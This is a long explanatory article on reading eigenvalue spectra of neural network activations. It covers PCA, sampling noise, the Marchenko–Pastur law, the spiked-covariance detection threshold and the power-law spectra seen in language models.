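# Telling signal from noise in the covariance spectra of neural network activations

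## Activations, covariance matrices and the three questions asked of an eigenvalue

The covariance spectrum of a neural network layer is a list of variances, called eigenvalues, that measure how widely the layer's activations spread in different directions as the network processes many inputs. Machine learning researchers compute these spectra for image classifiers and language models, and neuroscientists compute them for brain recordings. The calculation takes a few lines of code and needs no labelled data, which explains much of its popularity. Interpreting the result is harder, because a small sample, the choice of inputs and the network's training can each produce a large eigenvalue, and the cause can't be identified from the eigenvalue alone.

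GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through twelve blocks of computation. Between blocks, the state of the computation for each token is a vector of 768 numbers, called the token's activation at that layer. If a researcher feeds in 10,000 tokens of text and saves each token's activation after the third block, the result is a table with n = 10,000 rows and d = 768 columns, or equivalently a cloud of 10,000 points in a space of 768 dimensions. A single column rarely means much, so the researcher looks at the shape of the cloud.

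The centre of the cloud is the mean activation, x̄ = (1/n) Σ xᵢ. Its shape, to a first approximation, is the covariance matrix:

S = 1/(n−1) · Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ

The covariance matrix is a d × d table of numbers. The entry in row j and column k is positive when coordinates j and k tend to rise and fall together, and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. The diagonal entries are the variances of the individual coordinates. *Spectral Lens* (Liu, Paquette and Sous, 2026) uses this formula on language models, pooling every token position from a fixed set of held-out texts into one matrix. Some researchers divide by n instead of n − 1, which changes each entry by 0.01% at 10,000 tokens.

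The coordinate axes are arbitrary, and the cloud may be longest along a slanted direction that mixes hundreds of them. Projecting the n activations onto a vector a of length one gives n numbers with variance aᵀSa. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, show that the direction with the greatest variance must satisfy Sa = λa. A vector that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of S, and λ, the factor by which S stretches it, is its eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides by aᵀ gives aᵀSa = λ, so each eigenvalue is the variance along its own eigenvector. Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the direction of greatest variance, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to those already found, and so on until there are d of them. The full list of eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d is the spectrum. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries of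 S, which is the total variance, so a direction can be said to "explain 30% of the variance". The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, because −a satisfies the same equation and has the same variance as a.

### An example in two dimensions

Imagine a layer with only two numbers per activation, recorded on five tokens: (7, 5), (1, −1), (5, 1), (3, 3) and (4, 2). The mean is (4, 2). Subtracting it leaves (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0, 0). The squares of the first coordinates sum to 20, and so do the squares of the second, while the products sum to 9 + 9 − 1 − 1 = 16. Dividing by n − 1 = 4 gives

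S = [[5, 4], [4, 5]]

The eigenvalues solve (5 − λ)² − 4² = 0, so they are 9 and 1. The eigenvector for 9 is (1, 1)/√2, along which the two coordinates rise and fall together, and the eigenvector for 1 is (1, −1)/√2. The first direction holds 90% of the variance, even though the two original coordinates have equal variances.

Subtracting the mean matters because the leading eigenvector can otherwise tilt toward it. Without that step, the leading eigenvector in this example would lie about 31 degrees from the first axis instead of 45, because the mean lies at 27 degrees. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reports the same effect at full scale, with the mean direction dominating the uncentred spectrum of the embeddings it analyses.

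Often a researcher wants one number for how many directions share the variance. The participation ratio is a common choice:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The participation ratio equals 1 when a single direction holds all the variance and d when all d directions hold equal amounts. For the five tokens above, it is 10²/(81 + 1), or about 1.22. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe it as a soft count of the nonzero eigenvalues. If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is D. Adding one tiny eigenvalue raises the matrix's rank, which counts every nonzero eigenvalue in full, to D + 1, but barely changes the participation ratio. The ratio can be very low in real networks. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, found that two of GPT-2's 768 directions hold 90% of the variance after the third block,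 which limits the participation ratio to at most about 2.5.

### Population and sample

Suppose the researcher could draw unlimited text from one stated source, English Wikipedia for instance. The covariance matrix would settle down to a fixed limit,

C = E[(x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ],

where E stands for the average over the source and μ for the mean activation under it. This is the population covariance. It depends on the network and the layer, and just as much on the source: switch from Wikipedia to Python code and C changes, though every weight in the network is what it was before. "The covariance of layer three" is therefore an incomplete phrase until someone names the inputs. Jolliffe and Cadima make the general point about PCA, whose new variables are "defined by the dataset at hand, not a priori".

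Nobody has unlimited text. What the researcher holds is S, the sample covariance, computed from the n activations actually recorded, and S differs from C by sampling noise. The difference can be slight. Feucht (2026), in *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*, drew 800 points from a made-up two-dimensional activation space with a known population matrix:

C = [[0.90, −0.80], [−0.80, 3.50]]

S = [[0.95, −0.88], [−0.88, 3.43]]

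The eigenvalues of C are 3.73 and 0.67, and those of S are 3.71 and 0.67, so the estimate S could be used in place of C for most purposes.

But Feucht had 400 points for every dimension. Salfati's calibration set of 8,192 tokens supplies fewer than eleven per dimension for GPT-2, and only two for Mistral 7B, a larger model whose activations have 4,096 coordinates. A covariance matrix of that size has more than eight million distinct entries. In classical statistics, sample eigenvalues and eigenvectors converge on the population ones as n grows while d stays fixed, at least where the population eigenvalues are distinct. *James–Stein for the leading eigenvector* points out that this convergence can fail when d grows too. Chun and colleagues show that the participation ratio, which summarizes the spectrum in one number, is also heavily biased when computed in the usual way from a small sample.

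### What people use spectra for

The oldest use is to find directions worth interpreting. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace it back to 1991, when Elman applied PCA to the hidden states of a small recurrent network to follow their path as the network processed a sentence word by word. More recently, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, prompted three large language models to play 275 characters, from editor to jester, and averaged the activations over each character's replies. This gave 377 to 463 vectors per model, and 4 to 19 principal components, depending on the model, were enough to cover 70% of the variance. The leading component ran from bards and ghosts at one end to reviewers and consultants at the other, and Lu and colleagues interpret it as distance from the model's default Assistant character. However, Barez and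 colleagues note that PCA's directions must be orthogonal, whereas the features of interest may overlap, and that in recent benchmarks PCA did worse than most rival methods at detecting concepts and at steering a model's behaviour.

Other researchers focus more on the shape of the whole spectrum than on any one direction. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked effective rank, an entropy-based measure related to the participation ratio, through the training of two families of open language models. Effective rank collapsed early in training, then rose substantially while memorisation of short word sequences peaked. Liu and colleagues trained models with different batch sizes (the amount of data used per update) to the same loss and found that their spectra still differed. The steepness of the spectrum's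 tail early in training also predicted how the batch sizes would rank by the amount of text they eventually needed, with a mean rank correlation of 0.97 within model families.

Engineers use spectra to make models smaller. SliceGPT, a pruning method that *IrekoGPT* (2026) describes and builds on, runs calibration texts through a model, applies PCA to the activations at a layer, keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and folds the projection into the weights. For a given number of directions, this choice gives the smallest squared error in reconstructing the calibration activations. The guarantee covers only the activations on those texts, not the quality of the model's predictions.

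Monitoring is a newer application. *EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) computes the spectrum over a sliding window of recent activations while a model writes. It passes the leading eigenvalues, gaps and entropy to a small classifier trained to flag hallucinated answers and unfamiliar inputs.

### Three questions

All of these uses treat a large eigenvalue as a sign of something real, but they do not all need the same thing to be real. Three questions are at stake, and the literature often runs them together:

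1. Would the direction survive more samples?
2. Did training create it, or was it in the inputs?
3. Does the network use it?

To test whether an eigenvalue would survive in new data, a researcher can record fresh tokens from the same source and check whether the same eigenvector reappears, or compare the spectrum with that of pure noise of the same dimensions. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the noise spectrum in the simplest case, and *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it as a reference for noise-like activations. The amount of data needed depends on the purpose. *KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference* (2025) uses PCA to compress the vectors that a language model stores for earlier tokens. Its results improved much more between 10,000 and 100,000 calibration tokens than between 100,000 and 160,000, so the 10,000 tokens in the GPT-2 example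 would have been too few for that purpose.

A direction can persist however many fresh tokens are sampled, even if training did not produce it. Images and texts vary more in some respects than in others, and a network with random weights preserves much of that variation. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (Paquette and Xiao, 2026) proves a version of this for a single random layer: if the eigenvalues of the inputs fall off as a power of their rank, those of the layer fall off with the same exponent, up to logarithmic factors. Structure is inherited if it would also appear in an untrained copy of the network given the same inputs, and learned if training added it.

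The work on characters lacks a comparison with an untrained network. For one of the three models, Gemma 2 27B, Lu and colleagues also had the base version, which had not yet been trained as an assistant. They fed it the assistant version's replies and obtained nearly identical components. They infer that these axes were probably already present and came from the pretraining text. This is good evidence that assistant training did not create the axes. But the base model is also a trained network, and both versions processed the same replies. Separating what pretraining added from what the replies themselves contained would require running those replies through an untrained copy.

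To find out whether the network uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations along it and observe what happens to the output, because recording alone can't establish cause. Lu and colleagues did this with a direction close to their leading component (a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer, where 1 would mean the same direction). Pushing activations away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to give up their identity as an AI assistant and take on another role, so the models do use this direction. The size of the eigenvalue would have been a poor substitute for the experiment. When Salfati kept only GPT-2's top eight directions, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) rose from 47 to 3,441, even though those directions held about 95% of the variance.

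A hypothetical example shows that the three questions can have different answers for the same direction. A network learns to tell photographs of dogs from photographs of wolves, and a researcher records one layer's activations on 2,000 photographs, half taken at midday and half at dusk. The top eigenvector tracks brightness and accounts for 40% of the variance. It survives when the researcher repeats the analysis on another 2,000 photographs. An untrained copy of the network also has a top eigenvector that tracks brightness, so the direction came from the photographs. Setting every activation to its average value along that direction leaves accuracy unchanged, so the network does not use the direction to classify. Another direction, far down the spectrum, separates broad muzzles from narrow ones. Training created it, and accuracy falls sharply without it, but it carries so little variance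 that each new batch of 2,000 photographs yields a different eigenvector in its place.

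## What sampling alone does to a spectrum, and when a real direction shows

The easiest case to analyse is a layer with no structure, where the d coordinates vary independently, each with mean zero and variance σ². The population covariance is σ²I, where I is the identity matrix. Every direction has the same variance, so the population eigenvalues plot as a flat line, but the sample eigenvalues, plotted in order, form a slope. Johnstone and Paul (2018), in *PCA in High Dimensions*, simulated 100 such coordinates with σ² = 1 and got sample eigenvalues that ranged over a factor of ten. When they spaced the population eigenvalues evenly between 5 and 25, the sample eigenvalues ran from less than 1 to more than 50.

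The slope appears because PCA chooses its directions from the same data it uses to measure variance. For d = 4,096, the width of Mistral 7B, and n = 16,384 tokens of Gaussian data, the sample variance along a direction picked in advance has a standard error of √(2/n) of the true value, or about 1.1%. PCA instead searches all 4,096 dimensions for the direction along which these particular tokens spread the most, and the sample variance there is about 2.25σ², although the true variance is σ². The smallest eigenvalue is too small for the same reason, at about 0.25σ². The mean of the eigenvalues stays close to σ² because the total variance is a sum over coordinates and involves no search.

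### The Marchenko–Pastur law

The mathematicians Volodymyr Marchenko and Leonid Pastur found the exact shape of this spread in 1967. (The statistician Charles Stein derived the same special case independently, perhaps in the 1950s, but Johnstone and Paul note that he never published it.) Let d and n both grow while the aspect ratio γ = d/n stays fixed. The histogram of the sample eigenvalues then settles on the density

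f(x) = √((λ₊ − x)(x − λ₋)) / (2πγσ²x), for x between λ₋ and λ₊,

where the two edges of the bulk are

λ₋ = σ²(1 − √γ)² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + √γ)².

If γ is greater than 1, there are fewer tokens than dimensions, so the points have no variance in some directions. A fraction 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues are therefore exactly zero, and the density describes the rest.

For d = 4,096 and σ² = 1, a sample of n = 16,384 tokens gives γ = 0.25 and √γ = 0.5, so the edges are 0.5² = 0.25 and 1.5² = 2.25. With n = 409,600, a hundred tokens per dimension, the edges are 0.81 and 1.21. With n = 1,024, γ is 4, three quarters of the eigenvalues are zero, and the remaining 1,024 lie between 1 and 9. Salfati's calibration set of 8,192 tokens gives γ = 0.5 for Mistral 7B, so pure noise would fill the range from 0.09 to 2.91.

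The bulk has width 4σ²√γ, so halving the width takes four times as many tokens. The density is also lopsided. At γ = 0.25 it peaks at 0.45, well below the mean of 1, and tapers off gradually to the right. A sorted plot of these eigenvalues shows a few large values followed by a steady decline, with the largest nine times the smallest. A researcher could easily mistake this for structure.

This distortion also biases summary statistics of the spectrum. Under the law, the average squared eigenvalue is σ⁴(1 + γ), so the participation ratio of pure noise comes out as d/(1 + γ) when the true value is d. For d = 4,096, that is about 3,277 with 16,384 tokens and 819 with 1,024. This is the simplest case of the bias that Chun and colleagues describe.

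The law does not require Gaussian data. Johnstone and Paul report that the bulk is the same for any standardised entries that satisfy a mild condition on extreme values, which includes coordinates that only take the values −1 and 1. But the entries of the data table must be independent, across both coordinates and tokens, and have the same variance. The coordinates of a trained layer are correlated and have unequal variances, and neighbouring tokens come from the same sentence, so the law rarely describes real activations and is instead used as a baseline for comparison.

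Newly initialised weight matrices do meet the conditions, because their entries are independent random draws from one distribution. Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, start from this fact and follow the spectra of weights through training. Unlike with activation covariance, γ here is the ratio of the matrix's two sides, which the network's designer chooses, and computing the spectrum requires no sample of inputs. In wide image classifiers trained on the small CIFAR-10 dataset, a few outliers left the bulk, which stayed where it was. In language models and in classifiers with many classes, training reshaped the bulk, which is a reason to be cautious about the common practice of equating it with noise.

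### A test for the largest eigenvalue

The Marchenko–Pastur law describes the histogram as a whole. To interpret a single eigenvalue slightly above the edge, a researcher needs to know how much the largest eigenvalue fluctuates by chance. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, cite the result that the largest eigenvalue of pure noise converges to λ₊ in the limit. With finite data it fluctuates around λ₊, and the shape of the density determines the scale of the fluctuation. Near λ₊ the density falls to zero like √(λ₊ − x), so the expected number of eigenvalues within a distance δ of the edge is proportional to d·δ^(3/2). That number reaches one when δ is around d^(−2/3), so the largest eigenvalue typically lies about that far from the edge.

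Johnstone and Paul give the precise version for real-valued data, here with σ² restored:

λ₁ ≈ σ² [(1 + √γ)² + n^(−2/3) · (1 + √γ)^(4/3) · γ^(−1/6) · W]

W is a random number from the Tracy–Widom distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve with a mean of about −1.21 and a standard deviation of about 1.27. For 16,384 tokens in 4,096 dimensions with σ² = 1, the factor in front of W is 0.0034. Pure noise therefore gives a largest eigenvalue of about 2.246, with a standard deviation of about 0.004.

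W exceeds 0.98 only 5% of the time, so a largest eigenvalue above 2.253 is evidence against pure noise at the 5% level. Johnstone and Paul report that with carefully calibrated constants the cutoff is accurate even for fairly small d and n. To count directions, researchers often test each eigenvalue in turn, starting with the largest, until one fails the test.

The test depends heavily on σ², which has to be estimated. A 1% error in σ² moves the edge by 0.0225, nearly seven times the scale of the chance fluctuations, so an overestimate that size can hide a real outlier and an underestimate makes ordinary noise look like one. The null model also assumes equal variances and independent tokens. If either assumption is false, the largest eigenvalue can exceed the cutoff even when no single direction stands apart from the others.

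### The stock market precedent

Physicists working in finance were among the first to compare the law with real data. In *Noise Dressing of Financial Correlation Matrices*, from the late 1990s, Laloux, Cizeau and colleagues took the daily price changes of 406 S&P 500 stocks over 1,309 days and scaled each stock's changes to variance 1. With γ = 0.31, the bulk of pure noise would have ended at 2.42. The largest eigenvalue was about 25 times that. Its eigenvector had roughly equal weights on all 406 stocks, so it represented the market rising and falling as a whole.

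The market direction accounts for part of the total variance, and removing it lowers σ² for the rest to 0.85. Several other eigenvalues still exceeded the edge, so Laloux and colleagues treated σ² as adjustable and found the best fit at 0.74. The law then described 94% of the eigenvalues, while the top 6% carried 26% of the variance. Because they tuned σ² to match the histogram, the fit is better evidence for the shape of the bulk than for its position. The number of outliers also depends on the tuning, since lowering σ² from 1 to 0.74 moves the edge from 2.42 to 1.79.

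A second check needed no adjustable parameters. An eigenvector that contains no information should point in a random direction, so its 406 weights should follow a Gaussian distribution. The weights of eigenvectors well inside the bulk fit this distribution, but those of the market eigenvector clearly did not. The result mattered in practice because the standard theory of investment builds its least risky portfolios from the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, where Laloux and colleagues found mostly noise.

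### The spiked model and its threshold

Nobody needs a test to notice an eigenvalue 25 times above the edge. The harder problem is to say how strong a real direction must be before it shows at all. The usual model for this, which Johnstone proposed in 2001, adds one real direction to the noise:

Σ = σ²I + θuuᵀ

Σ is the population covariance, u is a unit vector, and θ is the variance along u beyond that of the noise. The population spectrum has one eigenvalue of σ² + θ, called the spike, and d − 1 eigenvalues of σ². Johnstone and Paul's example is the electrocardiogram, where heartbeats differ from the average beat in a few characteristic ways and the electrodes add noise to every reading.

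A spike produces an outlier only if

θ > σ²√γ.

This is the BBP threshold, named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who proved it for complex Gaussian data in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. Below the threshold, the largest sample eigenvalue has the same Tracy–Widom distribution as it would without the spike. Above it, the eigenvalue separates from the bulk, and its fluctuations are Gaussian and of order n^(−1/2). Baik and Silverstein found the value the outlier converges to for a much wider class of data, including real and non-Gaussian data, and for any aspect ratio.

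Setting σ² = 1 and writing ℓ = 1 + θ for the population eigenvalue, the outlier of a spike above the threshold tends to

λ = ℓ(1 + γ/(ℓ − 1)).

The outlier is always too high. The excess is γℓ/(ℓ − 1), which shrinks as the spike grows but never falls below γ. The sample eigenvector v is wrong as well. Its squared cosine with the true direction u, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a right angle, tends to

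cos² = (1 − γ/(ℓ − 1)²) / (1 + γ/(ℓ − 1)).

Below the threshold it tends to 0.

When γ = 0.25, the threshold is θ = 0.5, or ℓ = 1.5. A direction with ℓ = 1.4 has 40% more variance than any other in the population, yet it does not show in the sample spectrum, whose largest eigenvalue lies at the noise edge of 2.25. A direction with ℓ = 2 produces an outlier at 2 × 1.25 = 2.5, with a squared cosine of 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. One with ℓ = 5 produces an outlier at about 5.31, with a squared cosine of about 0.93. The table below repeats the calculation for three sample sizes at d = 4,096. Each cell gives the outlier's position and, in brackets, the squared cosine.

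| Tokens | γ | Noise bulk | ℓ = 1.4 | ℓ = 2 | ℓ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4 | 1 to 9, and zeros | no outlier | no outlier | 10 (0.38) |
| 16,384 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 2.25 | no outlier | 2.5 (0.60) | 5.31 (0.93) |
| 409,600 | 0.01 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 1.435 (0.91) | 2.02 (0.98) | 5.01 (0.997) |

These are limits for infinitely large matrices, but they work well at ordinary sizes. Baik and Silverstein simulated 2,000 samples in 1,000 dimensions with spikes at 3 and 4, for which the formula predicts outliers at 3.75 and 4.67. Gaussian data gave 3.78 and 4.59, and data consisting only of −1s and 1s gave 3.76 and 4.67. With 200 samples in 100 dimensions, the Gaussian outliers were at 3.55 and 4.66. Baik and Silverstein also included a direction with variance 0.1 instead of 1, which appeared below the bulk about where the theory predicts. A low-variance direction can appear below the bulk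 only when there are more samples than dimensions.

### Why there is a threshold

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché wrote that they had no intuitive reason for the critical value. Johnstone and Paul give one in an appendix, adapting an argument by Nadler that also explains the inflation and the misalignment.

Turn the axes so that the first one lies along u. The sample variance along this axis, s, is close to ℓ. The other d − 1 dimensions contain only noise, and a further rotation within them makes their own sample covariance diagonal, with noise eigenvalues λ₂, …, λ_d that fill the Marchenko–Pastur bulk. In the population, the first axis is uncorrelated with each noise axis. In the sample there is always some accidental covariance b_j, with mean zero and variance ℓλ_j/n. The matrix S now has nonzero entries only on its diagonal, in its first row and in its first column, and its largest eigenvalue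 x solves

x = s + Σ b_j² / (x − λ_j).

Each b_j² is of order 1/n. If d is fixed, the sum of these terms vanishes as n grows, and x converges to ℓ, as in classical statistics. If d grows in proportion to n, there are about γn terms, so their sum does not vanish, and the accidental correlations together push the eigenvalue up.

The sum tends to ℓγ·T(x), where T(x) is the average of λ/(x − λ) over the noise bulk. Working through the algebra reduces the equation to

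T(x) = 1/θ.

T(x) grows as x moves down towards the bulk, reaching a finite limit of 1/√γ at the edge. For a strong spike, 1/θ is small, so the equation T(x) = 1/θ has a solution above the edge, and the outlier appears there. If θ is less than √γ, 1/θ is larger than any value T takes outside the bulk, so the equation has no solution there and the spectrum has no outlier.

The same correlations tilt the eigenvector v away from u. If v is scaled to have weight 1 on u, its weight on noise axis j is b_j/(x − λ_j). The squares of these weights also add up to a nonzero constant, so the angle between v and u does not shrink to zero while γ stays fixed.

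Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009), in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations of large random matrices*, extend the argument beyond the Marchenko–Pastur shape to noise with almost any limiting spectrum, provided the spike points in a random direction relative to the noise. The threshold is then 1/T evaluated at the upper edge of the noise spectrum. It therefore depends on the bulk as well as the spike, and σ²√γ is its value only for white noise. They also prove that when there are several distinct spikes, each sample eigenvector above the threshold partly aligns with its own true direction and becomes orthogonal to the others, so each spike has to pass the threshold by itself.

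### A missing outlier does not show absence

At 16,384 tokens, the direction with ℓ = 1.4 does not raise the largest eigenvalue above what pure noise would produce, so the Tracy–Widom test detects it no more often than it raises a false alarm. The muzzle direction in the dogs and wolves example could also be below the threshold. Its sample eigenvector would then be unrelated to the true one, which would explain why it changes with every new batch of photographs.

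More data will reveal such a direction. According to *Statistical Physics and Representations in Real and Artificial Neural Networks* (Cocco, Monasson and colleagues, 2017), the number of samples n must exceed d/θ² when σ² = 1. For ℓ = 1.4 in 4,096 dimensions, that is 4,096/0.16 = 25,600 tokens. With 16,384 tokens, the top eigenvector gives no information about u. With 409,600, there is an outlier at 1.435, clear of the edge at 1.21, and its eigenvector has a squared cosine of 0.91 with u. Physicists call this "retarded learning" because the error seems not to improve over the first d/θ² examples, then falls steadily. Halving the excess variance θ quadruples the number of tokens needed.

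With finite data, a spike goes from hidden to visible gradually as ℓ increases. Johnstone and Paul describe a critical zone around the threshold with a width of order n^(−1/3), or about 0.04 for 16,384 tokens. A spike at ℓ = 1.5 is borderline.

The threshold applies only to looking at the top of the spectrum. Johnstone and Paul cite work by Onatski and others on a likelihood ratio test that uses all the eigenvalues. Below the threshold, this test detects a spike more often than chance, and its power rises to 1 as the spike approaches the threshold. Prior knowledge about u also helps. Cocco and colleagues report that if all its entries are known to be positive or zero, a constrained search needs only half as many samples.

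In the extreme case, a researcher already has a candidate for u, perhaps the difference between the average activations for broad and narrow muzzles on a separate set of photographs. No search is needed, so the detection threshold doesn't apply. If the candidate is right, projecting 16,384 Gaussian activations onto it gives a variance of 1.4 with a standard error of about 0.015, or about 1%, against a variance of 1 for a noise direction. PCA would miss the direction in the same data. A spectrum without outliers therefore shows at most that no single direction has an excess variance much above σ²√γ, and the layer may still have structure worth studying.

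### A visible outlier still points partly the wrong way

A direction above the threshold is detectable, but the sample eigenvector can still estimate it poorly. At γ = 0.25 and ℓ = 2, the squared cosine of 0.6 puts the sample eigenvector 39 degrees from the true direction, and two fifths of its squared length is noise. With 1,024 tokens, even the estimate of the strong direction at ℓ = 5 is off by 52 degrees, and its sample eigenvalue is 10, double the true variance.

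For Gaussian data, Johnstone and Paul explain, the error in v, meaning the part at right angles to u, is equally likely to point anywhere in the remaining dimensions, so the possible eigenvectors form a cone around u. If two researchers each record 16,384 fresh tokens, their eigenvectors will have unrelated errors. For ℓ = 2 the cosine between the two vectors will be about 0.6, an angle of 53 degrees, even though both researchers have found the same real direction. A real but weak direction should therefore produce moderate agreement between batches, while two noise eigenvectors in 4,096 dimensions would be almost perpendicular.

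The misalignment affects any claim about how much variance a direction explains. For ℓ = 2, the true variance along u is 2, but the sample eigenvalue is 2.5. Fresh tokens from the same source have a variance of 1 + θcos², or 1.6, along the sample eigenvector, because only part of that eigenvector lies along u. The drop from 2.5 in the calibration data to 1.6 in new text is not caused by any change in the inputs. For pure noise, the drop is from 2.25 to 1.

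The eigenvalue is fairly easy to correct by solving the inflation formula for ℓ, which turns 2.5 back into 2. Shrinkage methods build on this step. The eigenvector is harder to correct, because we can use the spectrum to estimate the size of its angle from u, but not the direction of the error. Only more tokens or outside knowledge about u can reduce that error. For example, if u involves only a few coordinates, methods that look for sparse eigenvectors can separate the signal in those coordinates from noise spread over all 4,096.

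### Two ways to write the threshold

The BBP threshold has two equivalent forms. Baik and Silverstein state it for the total eigenvalue, σ² + θ > σ²(1 + √γ). Cocco and colleagues state it for the excess, θ > σ²√γ, and *A Guide for Sparse PCA* also writes the squared cosine in terms of the excess, as (θ² − γ)/(θ² + γθ) in the present notation. Notation also varies. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché use γ² for n/d, so their critical value of 1 + 1/γ is the usual 1 + √(d/n). *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks* (Wang, Wu and Fan, 2024) extends the transition to the features of neural networks. It uses θ for the amplitude of a signal in the input data instead of its variance, and its threshold for the inputs is the fourth root of n/d.

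The two main forms of the condition are easy to mix up. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* writes the population covariance as σ²I plus terms θuuᵀ, which makes θ the excess, but then gives the condition for an outlier as θ > σ²(1 + √γ). That threshold applies to the total, σ² + θ, while θ itself only needs to exceed σ²√γ. With σ² = 1 and γ = 0.25, the paper's condition requires an excess above 1.5 when anything above 0.5 is enough. The direction with ℓ = 2 would then count as undetectable, even though its outlier appears at 2.5.

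As the number of tokens grows without limit, γ goes to zero and S converges to the population covariance, so every real difference in variance eventually shows. The threshold for θ must therefore also go to zero. The correct version does, but the mistaken one stops at σ², which would leave a direction with less than twice the noise variance undetectable however much data the researcher collected. The error doesn't affect the compression method in the same thesis, which compares sample eigenvalues directly with an estimate of the edge λ₊, but it would mislead a researcher deciding how many tokens to record. For a direction with an excess variance of 2σ² in 4,096 dimensions, the correct formula requires just over 1,024 tokens, and the mistaken one requires more than 4,096.

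## Why real activations do not fit the textbook noise model

With its weights fixed and any random components switched off, a neural network computes the same activation every time it processes the same text, apart from rounding error. It has no equivalent of the electrode noise in an electrocardiogram, which would remain however many heartbeats a doctor recorded. So every nonzero eigenvalue of the network's population covariance, even the smallest, measures a real difference between activations.

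"Noise" here can only mean sampling error or variance that somebody judges irrelevant by some other standard, for example because the network predicts equally well without it. Random matrix theory describes sampling error but cannot determine whether variance is relevant.

The spiked model makes it easy to confuse sampling noise with population variance. Its σ²I term is part of the population covariance, so more data never removes it, yet researchers often treat everything inside the bulk as noise. That makes sense for heartbeats. For a network, equal variance in all but a few directions is an assumption about the activations themselves, which researchers can check by plotting the spectrum.

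### Measured spectra look more like power laws

This assumption usually fails for real activations. On a log-log plot of eigenvalue against rank, the eigenvalues of language model activations tend to fall near a straight line. This indicates a power law, λⱼ ∝ j^(−α), with no flat stretch that could be attributed to white noise. In *Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations*, Liu, Paquette and Sous report exponents α below 1 in transformers (the architecture of GPT-2 and most other language models), rising gradually from layer to layer. Li and colleagues also found power laws in the last layer of the OLMo-2 and Pythia models, with an exponent that rose and fell during training. *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026) reports spectra close to power laws in a transformer's activations, with a generally steeper decline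 in a training run that had loss spikes.

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares layers before and after training in models of several sizes. The power-law exponent rose with depth and fell during training. Values above 1 occurred mainly in the deep layers of untrained networks, so a power law alone does not prove that a network has learned. The paper's reported values are hard to fully reconcile, because it describes trained layers as often below 1 but elsewhere cites measured exponents of about 1.2 to 1.3.

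An exponent of α = 0.7 spreads the variance over many more directions than an exponent of 1.2. In a layer with 768 dimensions and an exact power law, covering 80% of the variance takes about half of the directions at α = 0.7, about 24% at α = 1, and about 8% at α = 1.2. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025), which fits power laws to the feed-forward parts of language models, describes a sharp transition near 1.2, below which at least half the spectrum is needed, but the percentages calculated here change more gradually.

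The exponents depend on which ranks go into the fit. In *Spectral Lens*, Liu and colleagues used ranks 100 to 200 for 12-layer models, 200 to 400 for 36-layer models and 400 to 800 for 48-layer models, reasoning that larger models have more learned directions at the top. That may be sensible for their purpose, but it means that exponents from different studies can't be compared directly. A straight-looking line is also weak evidence for a true power law. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) ran likelihood tests on the eigenvalues of layers in five pretrained models, including GPT-2. The tests rarely favoured a power law over the alternatives and were mostly inconclusive. Those spectra appear to come from weights, not activations, but the statistical difficulty is the same. The exact curve matters less for the noise model than the absence of a flat bulk.

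### The Marchenko–Pastur law for unequal variances

Marchenko and Pastur's theory also covers populations with unequal variances. The density with edges at σ²(1 ± √γ)² is a special case, which, as *On the Strong Convergence of the Optimal Linear Shrinkage Estimator* (2013) points out, appears only when the population covariance is a multiple of the identity. The general law is an equation:

z = −1/m + γ ∫ t dH(t) / (1 + tm)

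H is the distribution of the population eigenvalues t, and z is a point on or near the real axis, where the sample eigenvalues lie. The function m(z) is the average of 1/(λ − z) over the eigenvalues λ of the n × n matrix whose entries are the inner products between activations, each divided by n. This matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as S. Solving the equation for m at complex values of z close to the real axis gives the density of the sample eigenvalues.

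Outside the bulk, the equation is easier to read after substituting s = −1/m:

z = s + γ ∫ s·t/(s − t) dH(t)

Here s is a true variance and z is the corresponding sample eigenvalue. The integral adds up the effects of chance correlations with the other directions. Directions with a variance t smaller than s push z up, those with a larger variance push it down, and the effect is strongest when t is close to s. If every other direction has variance 1, the equation becomes z = s(1 + γ/(s − 1)), the inflation formula for a spike. Wherever z stops increasing with s, true variances no longer have separate positions in the sample, and the eigenvalues merge into a continuous band.

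*Spectrum estimation for large dimensional covariance matrices using random matrix theory* states that, in the limit, the sample spectrum is not random and the population spectrum determines it completely. There is usually no closed formula for the sample spectrum in this limit, so Dobriban (2015), in *Efficient Computation of Limit Spectra of Sample Covariance Matrices*, developed software to compute it. In one example, half of the population eigenvalues are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and the rest are at the integers from 2 to 11. With a hundred samples per dimension, the sample spectrum still has eleven separate clusters, but the top two nearly touch. With fewer samples, clusters start to merge, and you could no longer tell from a histogram how many distinct variances there were.

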